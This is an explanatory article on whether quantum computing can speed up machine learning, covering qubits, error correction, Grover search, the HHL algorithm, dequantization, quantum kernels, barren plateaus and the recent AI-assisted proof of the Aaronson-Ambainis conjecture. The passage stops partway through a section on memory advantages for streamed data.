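# The effects of quantum computing on machine learning, and whether it needs separate oversight

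## How quantum computers work and where machine learning might use them

Quantum computers store information in the states of quantum systems, such as single ions or small superconducting circuits, and compute by manipulating those states. For a few problems, such as factoring large numbers and simulating molecules, they need far fewer steps than any known method for an ordinary ("classical") computer. In machine learning, which underlies nearly all of today's artificial intelligence, a program improves at a task by fitting itself to data. Researchers have tried for well over a decade to combine quantum computing with machine learning. *When Quantum Meets AI* (Hur, 2026) traces much of the early optimism to a fast quantum method for solving linear equations that Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published in 2009. If these efforts succeed, AI could become cheaper or more capable,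 and some of its computing could move to machines that rules written for AI chips do not cover. Whether quantum computers therefore need separate oversight depends first on what they can do.

### Qubits, interference and measurement

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, has two numbers called amplitudes, one for the outcome 0 and one for the outcome 1. When both are nonzero, the qubit is in superposition. Amplitudes are complex numbers and can be negative, and the chance of measuring an outcome is the square of the size of its amplitude. Measuring a qubit also erases its earlier amplitudes, so a qubit that has given 0 is left in the state 0. Two qubits have four amplitudes, for the outcomes 00, 01, 10 and 11, and n qubits have 2ⁿ, so a full description of 50 qubits takes about 10¹⁵ numbers.

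Suppose a hidden list holds two bits, and the task is to find out whether they are equal. A classical computer has to look up both. A quantum computer needs only one query, meaning a single request for a piece of the input. The method goes back to a 1985 procedure by David Deutsch, which *Quantum algorithms* (Dalzell, McArdle and colleagues, 2023) describes as essentially the first quantum algorithm.

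In its textbook form the machine has two qubits. The first holds the address. The query flips the second qubit if the list has a 1 at that address. The only other operation is the Hadamard gate, which turns a definite 0 into amplitudes of 1/√2 for both outcomes, and a definite 1 into the same pair with a minus sign on the amplitude for 1. Here are the four amplitudes, step by step, for a list with 0 at address 0 and 1 at address 1:

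| Step | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hadamard gate on both qubits | ½ | −½ | ½ | −½ |
| Query | ½ | −½ | −½ | ½ |
| Hadamard gate on the first qubit | 0 | 0 | 1/√2 | −1/√2 |

The query swaps the amplitudes of 10 and 11, because the list has a 1 at address 1. The last gate then adds and subtracts the amplitudes of states that differ only in the first qubit. For 00 it gives (½ − ½)/√2, which is zero, and for 10 it gives (½ + ½)/√2. This cancelling and reinforcing is called interference. Measuring the first qubit therefore gives 1 with certainty. If the two bits had been equal, the amplitudes for states with a first qubit of 1 would have cancelled instead, and the measurement would have given 0 with certainty. One query is therefore enough to tell whether the bits are equal, but it doesn't reveal the value of either bit.

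After the second step in the table, the machine is in an equal superposition of all four outcomes, but measuring it then would return one of them at random. A quantum computer therefore can't just try all answers at once and read off the best, although popular accounts often describe it that way. In *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?* (Quanta Magazine, 2021), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls that idea the "fundamental misstep" from which the other misunderstandings follow. A quantum algorithm helps only if its designer can make the contributions to wrong answers cancel without knowing the right answer in advance. So far, designers have managed this only by exploiting special mathematical structure in a problem.

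The huge number of amplitudes does not let qubits store a huge amount of retrievable data either. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) cites Holevo's bound, a theorem that measuring n qubits yields only about n classical bits. Interference also does not guarantee an advantage over a classical computer. The query in the example is a controlled-NOT gate, and a classical computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made only of Hadamard and controlled-NOT gates, as Aaronson's lecture notes *PHYS771 Lecture 10* explain.

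When a quantum computer is faster than a classical one, its advantage grows with the size of the problem, so no single figure describes how many times faster it is. If a classical computer needs N steps, a quantum computer needs about √N with a quadratic speed-up and may need only about log N with an exponential one.

### Physical and logical qubits

The example assumed perfect qubits. A physical qubit, the actual device in the hardware, picks up errors from stray fields, heat and imperfect control. If one operation in a thousand goes wrong, a run of 1,000 operations finishes without error about 37% of the time, and a run of 10,000 about once in 22,000 attempts. Useful applications need billions of operations. Troyer, Nayak and Martinis, who all work for companies in the field, put the low end of usefulness at about 100 qubits with error rates around one in 10¹⁰ (*Scalable logical qubits*,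 2026). They say large chemistry problems and codebreaking need more than 1,000 qubits with error rates of one in 10¹⁵ or lower. They see no way to reach such rates with physical qubits alone.

Error correction closes the gap by spreading the information of one logical qubit over many physical qubits. A classical computer can store three copies of a bit and take a majority vote, but an unknown quantum state cannot be copied, and measuring it directly would destroy it. A quantum computer instead measures auxiliary qubits linked to the data qubits. The results, called the syndrome, give information about the errors but not about the protected data. A classical program called the decoder then uses the syndrome to work out the correction.

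The threshold theorem of the 1990s shows that error correction can make the logical error rate as low as one likes by adding physical qubits, provided physical errors are rarer than a certain threshold. Dalzell and colleagues put the threshold at around 1% for the surface code, one of the most studied schemes. Below the threshold, the logical error rate is roughly proportional to (p/p₀)^(d/2), where p is the physical error rate, p₀ is the threshold and d is the width of the square grid of data qubits. If the physical error rate is a tenth of the threshold, widening the grid by two qubits cuts the logical error rate tenfold.

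Besides storing logical qubits reliably, a quantum computer has to operate on them without letting one fault spread into many. The decoder also has to keep pace, since a growing backlog of syndrome data would slow the computation exponentially. A fault-tolerant quantum computer does all of this fast enough to run long computations reliably. Troyer and colleagues complain that people use "logical qubit" for demonstrations of very different strength. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) describes one case in which a processor with 48 logical qubits could detect errors, but the experimenters discarded the affected runs instead of correcting them. Researchers have run small fault-tolerant computations. According to *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* (Ur Rehman, 2026), the company Quantinuum reported one with a universal set of operations,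 which is enough in principle for any algorithm.

### Where a quantum machine could enter

A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations. It turns its input, such as a piece of text, into a list of numbers, multiplies the list by a matrix of adjustable numbers (the weights) and applies a simple function to each result. The next layer does the same to those results with its own weights. Running a trained model means repeating this sequence for each piece of output. Training runs it on batch after batch of examples, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Most of the work in both cases is matrix multiplication. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Adding or multiplying two numbers is one FLOP, and multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the ordinary way takes about 2n³. *A Realistic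 End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* (Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of Meta's 65-billion-weight LLaMA model of 2023, which took 21 days to train on 2,048 graphics processors.

In *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap*, Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues (2025) looked for stages in developing and running a deep learning model where a known quantum algorithm might help. Before training, developers sort enormous datasets into clusters to remove duplicates and pick the most useful examples. The running time of some quantum clustering methods grows very slowly with the number of data points, provided the data fall into clean groups. During training, quantum linear algebra routines could do some of the matrix calculations, or a quantum circuit with adjustable settings could replace the network altogether. Developers also search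 for the best settings, such as the learning rate or the number of layers, and a quantum search finds the best of N options in about √N steps. Running a finished model also involves matrix calculations, so the same linear algebra routines might help there.

Quantum computers could also generate training data for networks that still run and train on classical chips, by simulating molecules and materials that classical computers handle badly. An article on the OECD's AI policy site, *How quantum technologies could open new frontiers for AI* (2026), adds quantum sensors as another source of data, since they can detect very small changes in magnetic fields, temperature or chemical composition. A quantum computer might be able to learn directly from data produced by quantum systems, without first converting them into classical numbers.

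These uses would affect AI in different ways. New data about molecules might give a model a capability it could not otherwise have. Faster matrix multiplication would produce the same model at lower cost, and developers might then spend the savings on a bigger one. Timing also matters, because even a large effect changes little for present policy if it is many decades away, and a small one could matter if it made AI advances arrive sooner.

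"Quantum advantage" is likewise vague unless the resource being saved is specified. A quantum machine may need less time for a task, less memory, fewer samples (examples or measurements to learn from) or less energy, and a gain in one of these need not bring a gain in another. For example, Huang and colleagues cite a proof about a list of 2ⁿ numbers that belongs to one of two known, mutually exclusive families. A sender can let a receiver determine the family by passing on about n qubits, whereas classical communication would take on the order of 2ⁿ bits. But if the list has no special structure, preparing those qubits can still take about 2ⁿ steps, so reducing what the receiver has to store does not make the whole job faster. Savings in samples matter most where each sample requires a laboratory experiment, and much less where text is plentiful. Energy use depends on cooling, lasers and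 control electronics as well as on the number of steps. The OECD site's article names energy efficiency as one of two main ways quantum computing could strengthen AI, but adds that nobody has yet demonstrated such savings at scale.

### Getting data in and answers out

Most of the data in machine learning are classical, such as text, images and tables of measurements. Data loading puts them into a quantum state, and readout extracts usable numbers by measurement. Although the amplitudes of 20 qubits can hold a million numbers, the circuit that prepares such a state from N arbitrary numbers needs on the order of N gates, as Dalzell and colleagues point out. Recovering all N amplitudes generally takes at least on the order of N fresh copies of the state, because each measurement uses one up. An algorithm whose main computation takes log N steps can therefore lose its whole advantage to loading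 and readout. The loss is smaller when most of the input numbers are zero, or when the user wants only a single summary figure. For this reason *Quantum Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, treats speed-up claims as conditional on how the data are loaded and what output is needed.

Many proposals get around the loading problem by assuming quantum random access memory, or QRAM. QRAM would look up entries in a list of N with the address in superposition, as the query in the two-qubit example did for a list of two. *QRAM* (Jaques and Rattew, 2023) defines it as an operation that takes an address i and a blank output and writes the i-th entry, Tᵢ, into the output, |i⟩|0⟩ → |i⟩|Tᵢ⟩, for every address in the superposition.

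That last condition causes the trouble, because a query in superposition has to involve every memory cell, whereas a classical memory chip can send a signal to just the cell it needs. Classical gates are also physical parts that are made once, while in most quantum hardware a gate is an operation that the control electronics must repeat for each query. Jaques and Rattew argue that the electronics needed to run a large QRAM in this active way could often solve the original problem classically just as fast. Their argument would not apply to a passive QRAM, which would need no outside control during a query, but they found at least one serious flaw in every existing proposal, such as a need for almost noiseless parts. They do think that smaller lookups can be worthwhile, for instance in chemistry. Theorems that count queries don't capture these hardware demands, because each lookup counts as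 one step however much hardware it takes.

Quantum hardware performs each operation far more slowly than classical chips do, so even a method that keeps its advantage after loading and readout is useful only for large enough problems. The crossover point is the problem size above which the quantum method becomes faster or cheaper, counting all overheads. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate it with a quantum machine that is 10¹³ times slower per step but needs only √N steps where the classical one needs N. Setting 10¹³√N equal to N gives N = 10²⁶, and the classical machine is faster on anything smaller. If the quantum method needed only log₂N steps, the crossover point would be about 5 × 10¹⁴.

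### Why different kinds of evidence disagree

In 2024 Junyu Liu and colleagues proved that, for sparse networks that meet certain further conditions, the number of steps a quantum computer needs for training grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of weights. Wolf and colleagues estimated the running time of the same procedure, from data loading to readout. They found that it would become faster than classical training only above 10²⁰ weights, where it would take more than 10¹⁹ seconds, or some 300 billion years. The two results are compatible because the theorem describes how the number of steps grows and leaves out the constant factors that help determine when the quantum method becomes faster. The real crossover could be lower than estimated, because Wolf and colleagues had to assume a less efficient equation solver than the one Liu's team used, as nobody had published a comparable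 estimate for the better one.

Theorems also differ in what they rule out. Huang and colleagues rank proofs that no classical method can do as well highest, followed by arguments that a classical match would overturn some widely believed conjecture. The case for a quantum algorithm is weaker if it only beats the best classical method known at the time. For example, a quantum algorithm for recommending products appeared to be exponentially faster than classical ones until researchers found a classical algorithm with comparable performance.

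Experiments on quantum processors include the noise and delays that theorems leave out, but they mostly test small problems, and their results depend heavily on the classical method chosen for comparison. Success on a handful of qubits is weak evidence that a method will work on a million times as much data, and failure is not conclusive either. Classical machine learning advanced largely by trial and error, and Gundlach and colleagues note that quantum researchers cannot yet work that way at full scale because they lack the machines.

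Forecasts also depend on a guess about how quickly hardware will improve. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate trends in superconducting qubits, assume that algorithms won't improve, and conclude that quantum computers are unlikely to have a meaningful impact on deep learning in the next decade or two. They concede that working fault-tolerant machines might speed up the discovery of better algorithms. Someone who expects that to happen can forecast a much earlier date from the same hardware trends.

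## What theorems say about faster learning

Predictions that quantum computers will speed up learning are based on a few algorithms whose running times have been analysed mathematically. The most widely applicable, a search method that Lov Grover published in 1996, gives the smallest gain. It needs about √N queries to find one item in an unsorted list of N.

### Grover search

Suppose that one of N items has a wanted property and that the order of the list gives no hint where it is. A classical computer has to check about half the items on average. Grover's algorithm starts by giving every item the same amplitude, 1/√N, and then repeats a round of two operations. The first is a query, which flips the sign of the wanted item's amplitude. The second replaces each amplitude a by 2m − a, where m is the average of all N amplitudes. After the flip, the wanted item lies far below the average and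 the others lie slightly above it, so the second operation pushes the wanted amplitude up and the others down. With eight items the amplitudes develop like this:

| Queries so far | Amplitude of the wanted item | Amplitude of each other item | Chance of finding the wanted item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.354 | 0.354 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 0.884 | 0.177 | 78.1% |
| 2 | 0.972 | −0.088 | 94.5% |
| 3 | 0.575 | −0.309 | 33.0% |

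The third query makes success less likely, so the algorithm has to stop at the right moment. In a long list, each early round adds about 2/√N to the amplitude of the wanted item, and roughly (π/4)√N rounds bring it close to 1. Searching a million items this way takes about 785 queries, compared with an average of about 500,000 for a classical search.

Charles Bennett and colleagues proved in 1997 that no quantum algorithm can do much better. They tracked how an algorithm spreads its queries over the list. An item's weight in a query is the probability that measuring the address register just before that query would give the item's address. The weights in one query add up to 1, so over T queries some item receives a total weight of at most T/N. Giving the wanted property to that item changes the final state by at most about 2T/√N. If T is much smaller than √N, the state is almost the same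 as for a list with no wanted item, and no measurement can reliably distinguish the two cases.

Many trial-and-error steps in machine learning fit this pattern, but the query count doesn't include the work each query takes. In a search over model settings, each query involves training a model and measuring its error, and the quantum computer has to run that whole procedure on a superposition of settings. Searching 10,000 settings would take about 80 such runs, one after another. Splitting the work among 100 machines makes a classical search 100 times faster but a Grover search only 10 times faster, because the number of runs each quantum computer needs is proportional to the square root of its share of the settings. Developers also seldom search blindly, since earlier results usually suggest which settings to try next.

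### The linear-systems algorithm

Hopes for an exponential speedup rested on linear algebra. Fitting a linear model by least squares, for example, means solving Ax = b, where the matrix A and the vector b come from the data and x holds the unknown weights. *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations* (Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, 2008) described a quantum method for such problems, now known as HHL.

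A suitable matrix has certain directions, its eigenvectors, along which it only stretches or shrinks a vector. The stretching factors are its eigenvalues. Solving Ax = b amounts to splitting b into parts along these directions and dividing each part by its eigenvalue, and HHL does this for all the parts in superposition:

1. It loads b into the amplitudes of about log₂N qubits.
2. A subroutine called phase estimation writes the eigenvalue λ of each part into a second group of qubits.
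3. The algorithm rotates one extra qubit so that its amplitude for the outcome 1 is C/λ, with the constant C small enough to keep this from exceeding 1.
4. It undoes the phase estimation and measures the extra qubit. If the outcome is 1, the first group of qubits holds the solution, with amplitudes proportional to the entries of x. If the outcome is 0, the run has failed.

If a matrix has eigenvalues 1 and ½, and b lies equally along both eigenvectors, each amplitude is 1/√2. With C = ½, the extra qubit's amplitude for the outcome 1 is ½ along the first eigenvector and 1 along the second, so the run succeeds with probability ½ × ¼ + ½ × 1 = 5/8. The surviving amplitudes are in the ratio 1 to 2, as required, because dividing by ½ doubles the second part.

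The running time is about s²κ²log(N)/ε, where N is the number of unknowns, s is the number of nonzero entries in each row, and ε is the error allowed. The condition number κ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. When κ is large, small changes in b can cause large changes in x, and the chance of success in the last step can fall to about 1/κ². Amplitude amplification, a generalisation of Grover search, cuts the number of repetitions from about κ² to about κ. Harrow and colleagues compare this running time with that of the conjugate gradient method, a standard classical method that takes about Ns√κ·log(1/ε) steps if all the eigenvalues are positive.

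For a system with a trillion unknowns, ten nonzero entries per row, a 1% error and a condition number of 100, these formulas give about 4 × 10⁹ quantum steps and 5 × 10¹⁴ classical steps, ignoring constant factors. With a condition number of a million, they give about 4 × 10¹⁷ quantum steps and 5 × 10¹⁶ classical steps, so the classical method needs fewer steps even though its step count grows exponentially faster with the number of unknowns, N.

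A later algorithm by Childs, Kothari and Somma (2015), in *Quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations with exponentially improved dependence*, replaced the factor 1/ε with a power of log(1/ε). According to *Quantum Algorithms for Computational Fluid Dynamics* (2026), their method also comes close to a linear dependence on κ. The gain in precision applies to the quantum state that holds the solution. The number of runs needed to extract a value from that state to within ε still grows at least as fast as 1/ε. A small condition number helps classical computers too. *Review of Quantum Algorithms for Systems of Linear Equations* (2015) lists a classical method whose running time grows only as a power of log N, but exponentially with κ. An exponential quantum speedup therefore requires κ to grow with N, but slowly.

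Aaronson's 2015 paper *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms* set out four conditions for the exponential gain to survive in an application. First, the computer must be able to load b quickly, from QRAM or a simple formula, and a few entries of b must not be much larger than the rest. Second, it must be able to apply A efficiently as a quantum operation, which it can do if A is sparse (mostly zeros) and a program can find the nonzero entries. Third, A's condition number must stay small. Fourth, the user must accept a summary of x, such as a weighted total, to avoid a slow full readout. A fair comparison is then with the best classical method for getting that summary, which may be much faster than computing all of x.

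When all this holds, there is good reason to think that no classical algorithm can match HHL in general. Harrow and colleagues showed how to rewrite any quantum computation of T gates as a sparse system of equations with a condition number proportional to T. The solution contains the state of the computation at every step, and sampling from it gives the finished result at least a tenth of the time. A classical algorithm as fast as HHL could therefore efficiently simulate any quantum computer, including one that factors large numbers. But the matrices in this proof encode quantum circuits, and equations from ordinary data may be much easier to solve.

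### How classical sampling caught up

Machine learning data often have a different kind of simplicity, called low rank. If shoppers' preferences depend on a handful of tastes, then a table of millions of shoppers and products is close to a combination of a few patterns, even though hardly any of its entries are zero. Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash used low rank in a quantum recommendation algorithm in 2016. It takes one shopper's ratings, keeps only the part that fits the main patterns, and measures the result to get a product the shopper probably likes. The user wants only one good product, so readout isn't a problem, and the running time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the table's size.

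In 2018 Ewin Tang, then an undergraduate, tried to prove that no classical algorithm could match Kerenidis and Prakash's quantum recommendation algorithm, and found one that did. Tang explains in *Research statement* that earlier quantum proposals typically assumed the data were already in quantum states and did not count the resources needed to put them there. But Kerenidis and Prakash specified how to store the ratings, which made a fair comparison possible.

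Their method stores each row of the table as a tree of sums. For a row with the entries 1, 2, 2 and 4, the bottom level of the tree holds the squares 1, 4, 4 and 16, the next level holds 5 and 20, and the top holds 25. With QRAM access to the tree, a quantum computer can quickly prepare a state with the amplitudes 1/5, 2/5, 2/5 and 4/5. A classical computer can use the same tree to draw random samples. It starts at the top, goes left with probability 5/25 or right with probability 20/25, and chooses in the same way at the next level. It picks the four entries with probabilities 1/25, 4/25, 4/25 and 16/25, which are the same as the probabilities from measuring the quantum state.

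Samples of this kind favour the large entries, and in a low-rank table a modest number of samples reveals the main patterns. Tang's algorithm samples some rows and columns, works out the patterns from the small table they form, and uses those patterns to draw a product to recommend to the shopper. The size of the small table depends on the rank and the accuracy required, but not on the number of shoppers or products. Low rank had attracted quantum researchers because it leaves a signal strong enough to recover by measurement. Tang pointed out that a signal that strong also shows up in very small samples of the data.

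Finding a classical algorithm that removes most of a claimed quantum speed-up is now called dequantization. Tang and collaborators later dequantized other low-rank methods, including principal component analysis (which finds the directions in which data vary most), regression, clustering and support vector machines (which separate two classes of examples with as wide a margin as possible). By Tang's count, nine of the most notable quantum machine learning algorithms have lost their exponential speed-up. A smaller speed-up may remain, because the running times of the classical replacements grow with high powers of the rank and the precision. Juan Miguel Arrazola and colleagues tested several of these replacements in 2019 and found they did well only on enormous matrices with very low rank and small condition numbers.

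HHL has not been dequantized for sparse matrices of high rank, because small samples do not capture them. Tang mentions a few other algorithms that have kept their advantages, such as a method for finding holes and loops in the shape of a dataset, but regards those advantages as limited to unusual, specialised cases. Dequantization also doesn't apply to unknown quantum states from an experiment, which nobody can store as a tree of sums, and it doesn't rule out savings in memory. For ordinary data, though, it removed the gain in the low-rank case, which learning problems resemble most.

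### A proven gap on constructed data

In 2021 Yunchao Liu, Srinivasan Arunachalam and Kristan Temme proved that, if a standard cryptographic assumption is true, a quantum computer can learn to classify certain classical data that no efficient classical learner can. Their method uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two examples are. Hur describes quantum kernel methods as one of the two main approaches for near-term machines. In these methods, a fixed circuit turns each example into a quantum state, and the overlap between two states gives the similarity score for the two examples. A classical algorithm such as a support vector machine then uses the scores to sort the examples into classes.

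The data are whole numbers from 1 to p − 1, where p is a large prime. For a suitable base g, each of these numbers is the remainder when some power of g is divided by p. The exponent is the number's discrete logarithm. With p = 11 and g = 2, for example, the exponents 0 to 9 give 1, 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3 and 6. Liu and his co-authors put one unbroken half of this sequence in the first class and the rest in the second. If the first class is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 5, it has no obvious pattern in numerical order, but someone who can compute discrete logarithms can identify its members by checking whether the exponent is below 5.

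For primes with many hundreds of digits, no known classical algorithm can compute discrete logarithms in a reasonable time. The proof shows that a classical learner that did noticeably better than guessing would provide such an algorithm. The quantum circuit turns a number x into an equal superposition of a long run of numbers: x, xg, xg² and so on. Two numbers with similar exponents have overlapping runs, so the kernel recovers the hidden order, and a support vector machine can then classify new examples with at least 99% accuracy. The result also holds when the computer estimates the overlaps from a limited number of measurements. The circuit uses a method from Peter Shor's 1994 work on factoring and would need a fault-tolerant machine.

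The examples are classical and easy to make, since one only has to choose an exponent, compute the power and write down its class. The theorem therefore shows that quantum learners can have an exponential advantage on classical data, but not that photographs or sentences contain a similar structure. Liu and his co-authors knew the hidden rule and designed the kernel to fit it, while a developer with a natural dataset usually knows no such rule. In 2021 Jonas Kübler, Simon Buchholz and Bernhard Schölkopf found that, without such knowledge, a general-purpose quantum kernel on many qubits needs exponentially many examples to learn. They concluded that an advantage requires knowledge about the problem that developers can build into a quantum kernel but not easily into a classical one.

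### Circuits that are hard to train or easy to simulate

Most experiments on today's hardware use variational circuits, whose gates have adjustable angles. A classical computer runs the circuit many times, calculates an error from the averaged measurements, and changes the angles to reduce it. For common types of gate, it can find how sensitive a measured average is to an angle by running the circuit with that angle a quarter turn higher, then a quarter turn lower, and taking half the difference between the two averages.

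Jarrod McClean and colleagues proved in 2018 that this breaks down for large random circuits. The slopes average zero, and their variance shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits, so the error is almost flat nearly everywhere. They called this a barren plateau. It arises because the circuit scatters the 2ⁿ amplitudes of its n qubits almost at random, so the average of any measured quantity is nearly the same whatever the angles are. If the variance is 1/2ⁿ, a typical slope at 50 qubits is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Averaging M measurements leaves an error of roughly 1/√M, so it would take around 10¹⁵ runs just to learn which way to turn one angle.

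Later work found barren plateaus even in shallow circuits if the error measure depends on all the qubits jointly, and noise can also produce them. Quantum kernels have a related problem. In large general-purpose circuits, all pairs of different examples can be almost equally dissimilar. Restricting the circuit helps. In tests on images of handwritten digits, Hur found that training the data-encoding step made similarity scores vary more and made the circuit less expressive, meaning it reached a narrower range of states.

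In 2023 Marco Cerezo and colleagues argued that such restrictions usually remove the reason for using a quantum computer. They examined the main families of circuits proven to avoid barren plateaus, such as shallow circuits that measure a few qubits at a time and circuits with strong symmetries. In each case, the relevant part of the computation took place in a space that grows only polynomially with the number of qubits, which is small enough for a classical computer to track. The classical computer may first need some measurements from a quantum device, but the training can then run classically. In 2024 Pablo Bermejo and colleagues supported this argument with a popular design, the quantum convolutional network. They used such measurements to simulate classically how it classifies phases of matter, for systems of up to 1,024 qubits.

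Cerezo and colleagues did not claim a theorem about all possible circuits, and there are counterexamples. In 2024 Elies Gil-Fuster and colleagues constructed models that are trainable and, under standard assumptions, impossible to simulate efficiently, though they left open whether these have any practical use. The proofs also describe typical starting angles, so a well-chosen starting point might lie in a small region where the slopes are useful and simulation is hard. But someone has to find that point, and slopes of a reasonable size do not guarantee success. In 2022 Eric Anschuetz and Bobak Kiani showed that many shallow circuits without barren plateaus are full of poor local minima, where training gets stuck. Known variational circuits therefore offer much weaker grounds for expecting an exponential gain than HHL or the discrete-logarithm kernel do.

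### Why exponential savings need structure

The kernel's advantage depends on a hidden order in the numbers, and Shor's factoring algorithm depends on a repeating pattern in a very long sequence. Grover search needs no pattern, but it only reduces the number of queries to roughly its square root. Aaronson and Ambainis (2014) made this observation precise in *The Need for Structure in Quantum Speedups*. They conjectured that if a quantum algorithm makes T queries to a string of bits and answers yes or no, then for most strings a classical algorithm can estimate the quantum algorithm's probability of answering yes, using a number of queries that grows only as a fixed power of T.

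The words "for most strings" are essential. Aaronson and Ambainis describe a problem in which the "yes" strings contain a rare hidden pattern. Each "no" string differs from every "yes" string in at least a tenth of its bits. A quantum computer can tell the two kinds apart with exponentially fewer queries than a classical one. But almost all allowed strings are "no" strings, so a classical program that always answers "no" is nearly always right.

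Aaronson and Ambainis also found a way to approach the conjecture as a question about polynomials, without referring to quantum computers. Robert Beals and colleagues had proved in 1998 that the probability that a quantum algorithm answers yes after T queries is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2T. The influence of a bit on a polynomial is the squared change in the polynomial's value when the bit flips, averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) uses the example 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃. Flipping x₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes the value by 0.2 when x₂ is 1 and by nothing when x₂ is 0, so its influence is the average of 0.04 and 0, which is 0.02.

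Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that if such a polynomial always lies between 0 and 1, has low degree and varies a reasonable amount, then at least one bit has a sizeable influence on it, however many bits there are. If so, a classical algorithm could repeatedly read the most influential bit and put its value into the polynomial until what remains is nearly constant, then use that value as its estimate.

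The conjecture has remained unproved for 18 years. Aaronson reports in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof in 2019 but withdrew it after Paata Ivanishvili found an apparently fatal flaw in one of its lemmas. In August 2026, Blanc, Docter and colleagues proved the prediction about quantum algorithms in *Quantum Speedups Require Structure or Depth*, but only for algorithms that make their queries in a fixed number of rounds, with all the queries in a round running in parallel. They did not settle the conjecture about polynomials. Even the single-round case had been open, although one round is enough for Shor's period-finding.

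The full proof appeared in November 2026 in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026). David Turturean works at Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a company whose research system found the proof using an unreleased Anthropic model. According to PSI, the system had a complete proof on the third day of its run. Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step by computer, accepted it.

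A central idea of the proof is the certificate, a set of bits in an input that is enough to determine the answer. A certificate for yes and a certificate for no must share at least one bit, because otherwise some input would contain both and need both answers. So if all certificates are small, some bits must occur in many of them. The main step in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account for specialists, is an inequality showing that if certificates are small, some bit has large influence. The inequality uses a weighted version of certificates, which earlier research had shown to be small for low-degree polynomials. Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026), in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*, needed only a special case of the inequality. They had spent four months on a similar approach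 with the help of ChatGPT and had been missing only this step.

Some commentators drew much larger conclusions. The machine learning researcher Pedro Domingos wrote that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) replied that the theorem excludes only a kind of speed-up that he and most of his colleagues had never expected. The theorem does not affect Shor's algorithm or the simulation of molecules. It covers only yes-or-no questions, not search problems, in which the computer must produce a solution. In 2022 Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found a search problem that quantum algorithms can solve with exponentially fewer queries than classical ones, even on random input.

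The theorem rules out exponential savings in queries for a learner that has to answer a yes-or-no question about data that look like random bits. Girish, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Variants of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture*, had shown that the conjecture implies the same limit for independent bits that favour 0 or 1. The theorem doesn't apply to text and images, because their bits are far from independent, but nobody has shown that quantum algorithms can exploit the patterns in them. Training also has to produce a long list of weights, which makes it more like a search problem than a yes-or-no question. Swayne (2026) points out in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that the theorem limits how often an algorithm reads its input, not how long it computes. Aaronson and Ambainis set HHL's problem apart from their discussion of structure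 because it can encode any quantum computation.

### Constants, clock speeds and typical data

A fixed power can still allow a very large number of classical queries. Turturean's bound is (4T)⁸/(ε¹⁴δ⁸), where T is the number of quantum queries, ε is the error allowed in the estimated probability, and δ is the fraction of inputs on which the estimate may fail. With ten quantum queries and both tolerances at 10%, the bound is about 7 × 10³⁴. Huffstutler and colleagues lowered the exponent of T to six for an equivalent version of the problem, but did not give the constant factor. The number of classical queries actually needed is probably far smaller, but the theorem allows larger speedups than Grover's. Such speedups exist for some artificial yes-or-no problems with no restriction on the input, where the best deterministic classical algorithm needs about the fourth power of the number of quantum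 queries.

Running-time formulas also leave out how much more slowly quantum hardware performs each step, so they aren't enough to determine the problem size at which a quantum computer becomes faster.

Most of these theorems also compare methods on the worst possible inputs or on random ones, and real data are neither. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved around 1990 that training even a three-node neural network is NP-complete, so probably no efficient algorithm can do it for every dataset. Developers now routinely train networks with many billions of weights because the data they use are much easier than the worst case. Variational circuits might likewise be easier to train than the theorems suggest, since the barren plateau results describe typical random circuits, not every circuit that someone might design. But classical methods also often do far better on real data than their worst-case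 bounds suggest, which is a reason to doubt that a proven quantum advantage will carry over to practice.

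## A proven memory advantage on classical data

A quantum computer that saved no time could still be useful if it needed much less memory. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, proved that a small quantum machine can classify and summarise large classical datasets, and that any classical machine needs exponentially more memory to do this equally well. The team, from Caltech, Google, MIT and the quantum computing company Oratomic, did not have to assume, as Liu, Arunachalam and Temme did for their kernel, that some problem is hard for classical computers. The proof would hold even if quantum computers turned out to be no faster than classical ones. It is the strongest theoretical case so far that quantum machines can help with ordinary data, but saving memory this way takes a great deal of time.

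### Three tasks on a stream of data

In the proof, the data arrive one random sample at a time, and the machine discards each sample after processing it. The machine's size is the number of bits, or qubits for a quantum machine, that it keeps from one sample to the next. The classical machine has unlimited time to compute between samples.

The theorems cover three tasks. In the linear-systems task, the samples reveal parts of a matrix A and a vector b, and the machine has to estimate a property of the solution of Ax = b. In classification, each sample is an example with one of two labels, and the machine has to predict the labels of new examples. It uses a least-squares support vector machine, which multiplies each feature (such as how often a certain word occurs in a film review) by a weight, adds the results and predicts the label from the sign of the total. In dimension reduction, the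 machine has to find the direction in which the data vary most and place new examples along it.

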